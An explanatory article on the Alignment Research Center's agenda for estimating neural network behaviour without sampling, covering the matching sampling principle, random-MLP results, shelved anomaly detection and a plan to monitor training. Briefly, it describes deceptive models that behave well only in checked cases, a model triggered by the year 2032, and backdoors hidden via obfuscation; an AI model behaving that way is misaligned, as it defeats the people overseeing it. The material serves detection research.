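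Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that methods using a model's internals are more promising for rare failures, such as a model behaving normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tried several of these methods on transformers with one to four layers.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same computing time. With random sampling, the average of N outputs with variance V has an expected squared error of V/N. For a model that answers yes half the time, 10,000 samples typically give an estimate within about half a percentage point of the true rate.

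The estimator may also use an explanation of the network that is not much longer than the list of the network's weights. Without a further rule, this would make the principle trivial, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to handle a randomly chosen question c about the network. On average over these questions,

E[(estimate for c − true answer for c)²] ≤ E[V(c)] / N

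where V(c) is the variance of the outputs for that question. A short explanation cannot list the answers to every possible question, so it has to describe the network in a way that helps with most of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume the cases it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. A deceptive model behaves well precisely in the cases people check, so good behaviour there should not count as evidence about the rest.

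An example from ARC uses the Liouville function, which is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number. For instance, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three factors and its value is −1. The task is to estimate the function's average value over all numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 values of 1 and 480 of −1. The sum is 40, so a sampling estimate would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the values are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its first estimate is therefore zero, and the 1,000 checked values change it only by their own contribution to the total, giving 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

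If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, while a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more. Mathematicians have proved that the values balance out, but assuming independence would require the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven.

The same method would fail badly on a function that seemed random but was nearly always 1, because the estimate would still be close to zero after 1,000 checks. ARC answers that such a strong pattern must have a reason, which someone could describe to the estimator. So the principle depends on the earlier conjecture that every surprising regularity has a reasonably short explanation.

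ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons whose weights are random. The estimator starts with the known distribution of inputs and computes how each layer changes it. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron passes on positive inputs but turns negative ones into zero. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation needs no samples, while an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

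In later layers, the inputs no longer follow exact bell curves. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which describe a distribution's mean, spread and finer details of shape, including how neurons vary together. Tracking more of them takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that the method beats sampling for networks with many neurons in each layer. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

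The result is good evidence that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate a network's average output. But random weights contain none of the structure that training creates, so the result leaves out the hardest part of the problem. ARC's wider conjecture also covers trained networks. It implies, for example, that someone could accurately predict how often one chess network would beat another without running any games.

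### On the back burner

An ARC researcher's 2026 overview of the group's work lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional addition and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well. He wrote that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not say how the method would work and did not think his colleagues could either, though many of them still believed it was possible.

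Researchers have tried to make the idea precise. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stated a fairly exact test, but it depended on a definition of a "reason" that ARC did not have. *MAD Agenda*, a post by another researcher, aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. Such conjectures may help, but ARC's difficulty was finding one that would also capture the difference between good and bad reasons in a real model.

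ARC said it moved on because the goal of beating sampling was more concrete and more directly connected to useful applications. It did not cite a hardness result as its reason. ARC has postponed anomaly detection rather than rejected it. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he still expected explanations to help developers train models according to the causes of what people observe. ARC had spent little time on this recently because he thought the main difficulty would be finding explanations at all.

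### Should researchers watch training?

Complexity theory influenced the new plan more clearly than it influenced the decision to set aside the old one. Because indistinguishability obfuscation could hide a network's structure from any efficient analysis of its finished weights, the 2026 overview proposes recording each new piece of structure as training adds it.

An obfuscator shows why this might help. Someone who watched it at work would have seen the original program, along with any secret key.

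ARC has stated a version of the matching sampling principle for this purpose. A second algorithm runs alongside training, with access to the same random numbers, and builds an explanation of the network. If a dishonest trainer used some of those random numbers as the key to a backdoor, the second algorithm would have the key too. It may take about as much computing time as training does. If it took exactly as long, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

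The argument gives a good reason not to rely on finished weights if a method has to work in the worst case, as ARC requires. It does not establish that developers must watch training to understand the networks they actually build, because those networks may contain no obfuscated programs. ARC's researchers had thought that ordinary training was unlikely to produce one.

Watching training may also not be enough to understand the finished network. Someone watching an obfuscator would see the readable program it starts with, but training starts with random weights and changes many of them slightly at each step. The network's structure may never be easy to read during training, in which case a complete record of the process could be as hard to understand as the finished network.

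The formal version also claims only that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for every training method, possibly a different one for each, and developers may have no way to find it. Suppose a training method starts from a program that someone has already obfuscated. An explaining algorithm that contained the original program could satisfy the principle, but a developer who had never seen the original would not know how to write that algorithm.

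Something similar could happen without cryptography. Companies often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and Matolcsi asked what ARC would do if nobody had monitored the original training. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

There is very little evidence so far that training can be monitored this way. ARC acknowledges in its overview that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. The overview's writer says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". The networks with random weights cannot provide such an example because they are untrained. ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but said it still could not fully explain even very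 simple trained models.

The overview uses AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, to illustrate what a useful record might contain. AlphaZero had no outside training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training fully determine its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating all of the training. ARC currently guesses that an estimator would need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use. ARC has not worked out how to produce them.

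Christiano described the plan as two bets. He thought it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gave a less than 50 per cent chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. His main evidence was that mathematicians have discovered thousands of interesting patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand too.

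That record is encouraging, but it has exceptions. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi reported that ARC had looked for a simple argument for it and found none. Patterns that gradient descent finds in a network with a trillion weights could be much harder to explain than the ones mathematicians choose to study.

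The overview was still the latest post on ARC's website on 12 November 2026. In August, Christiano had given ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
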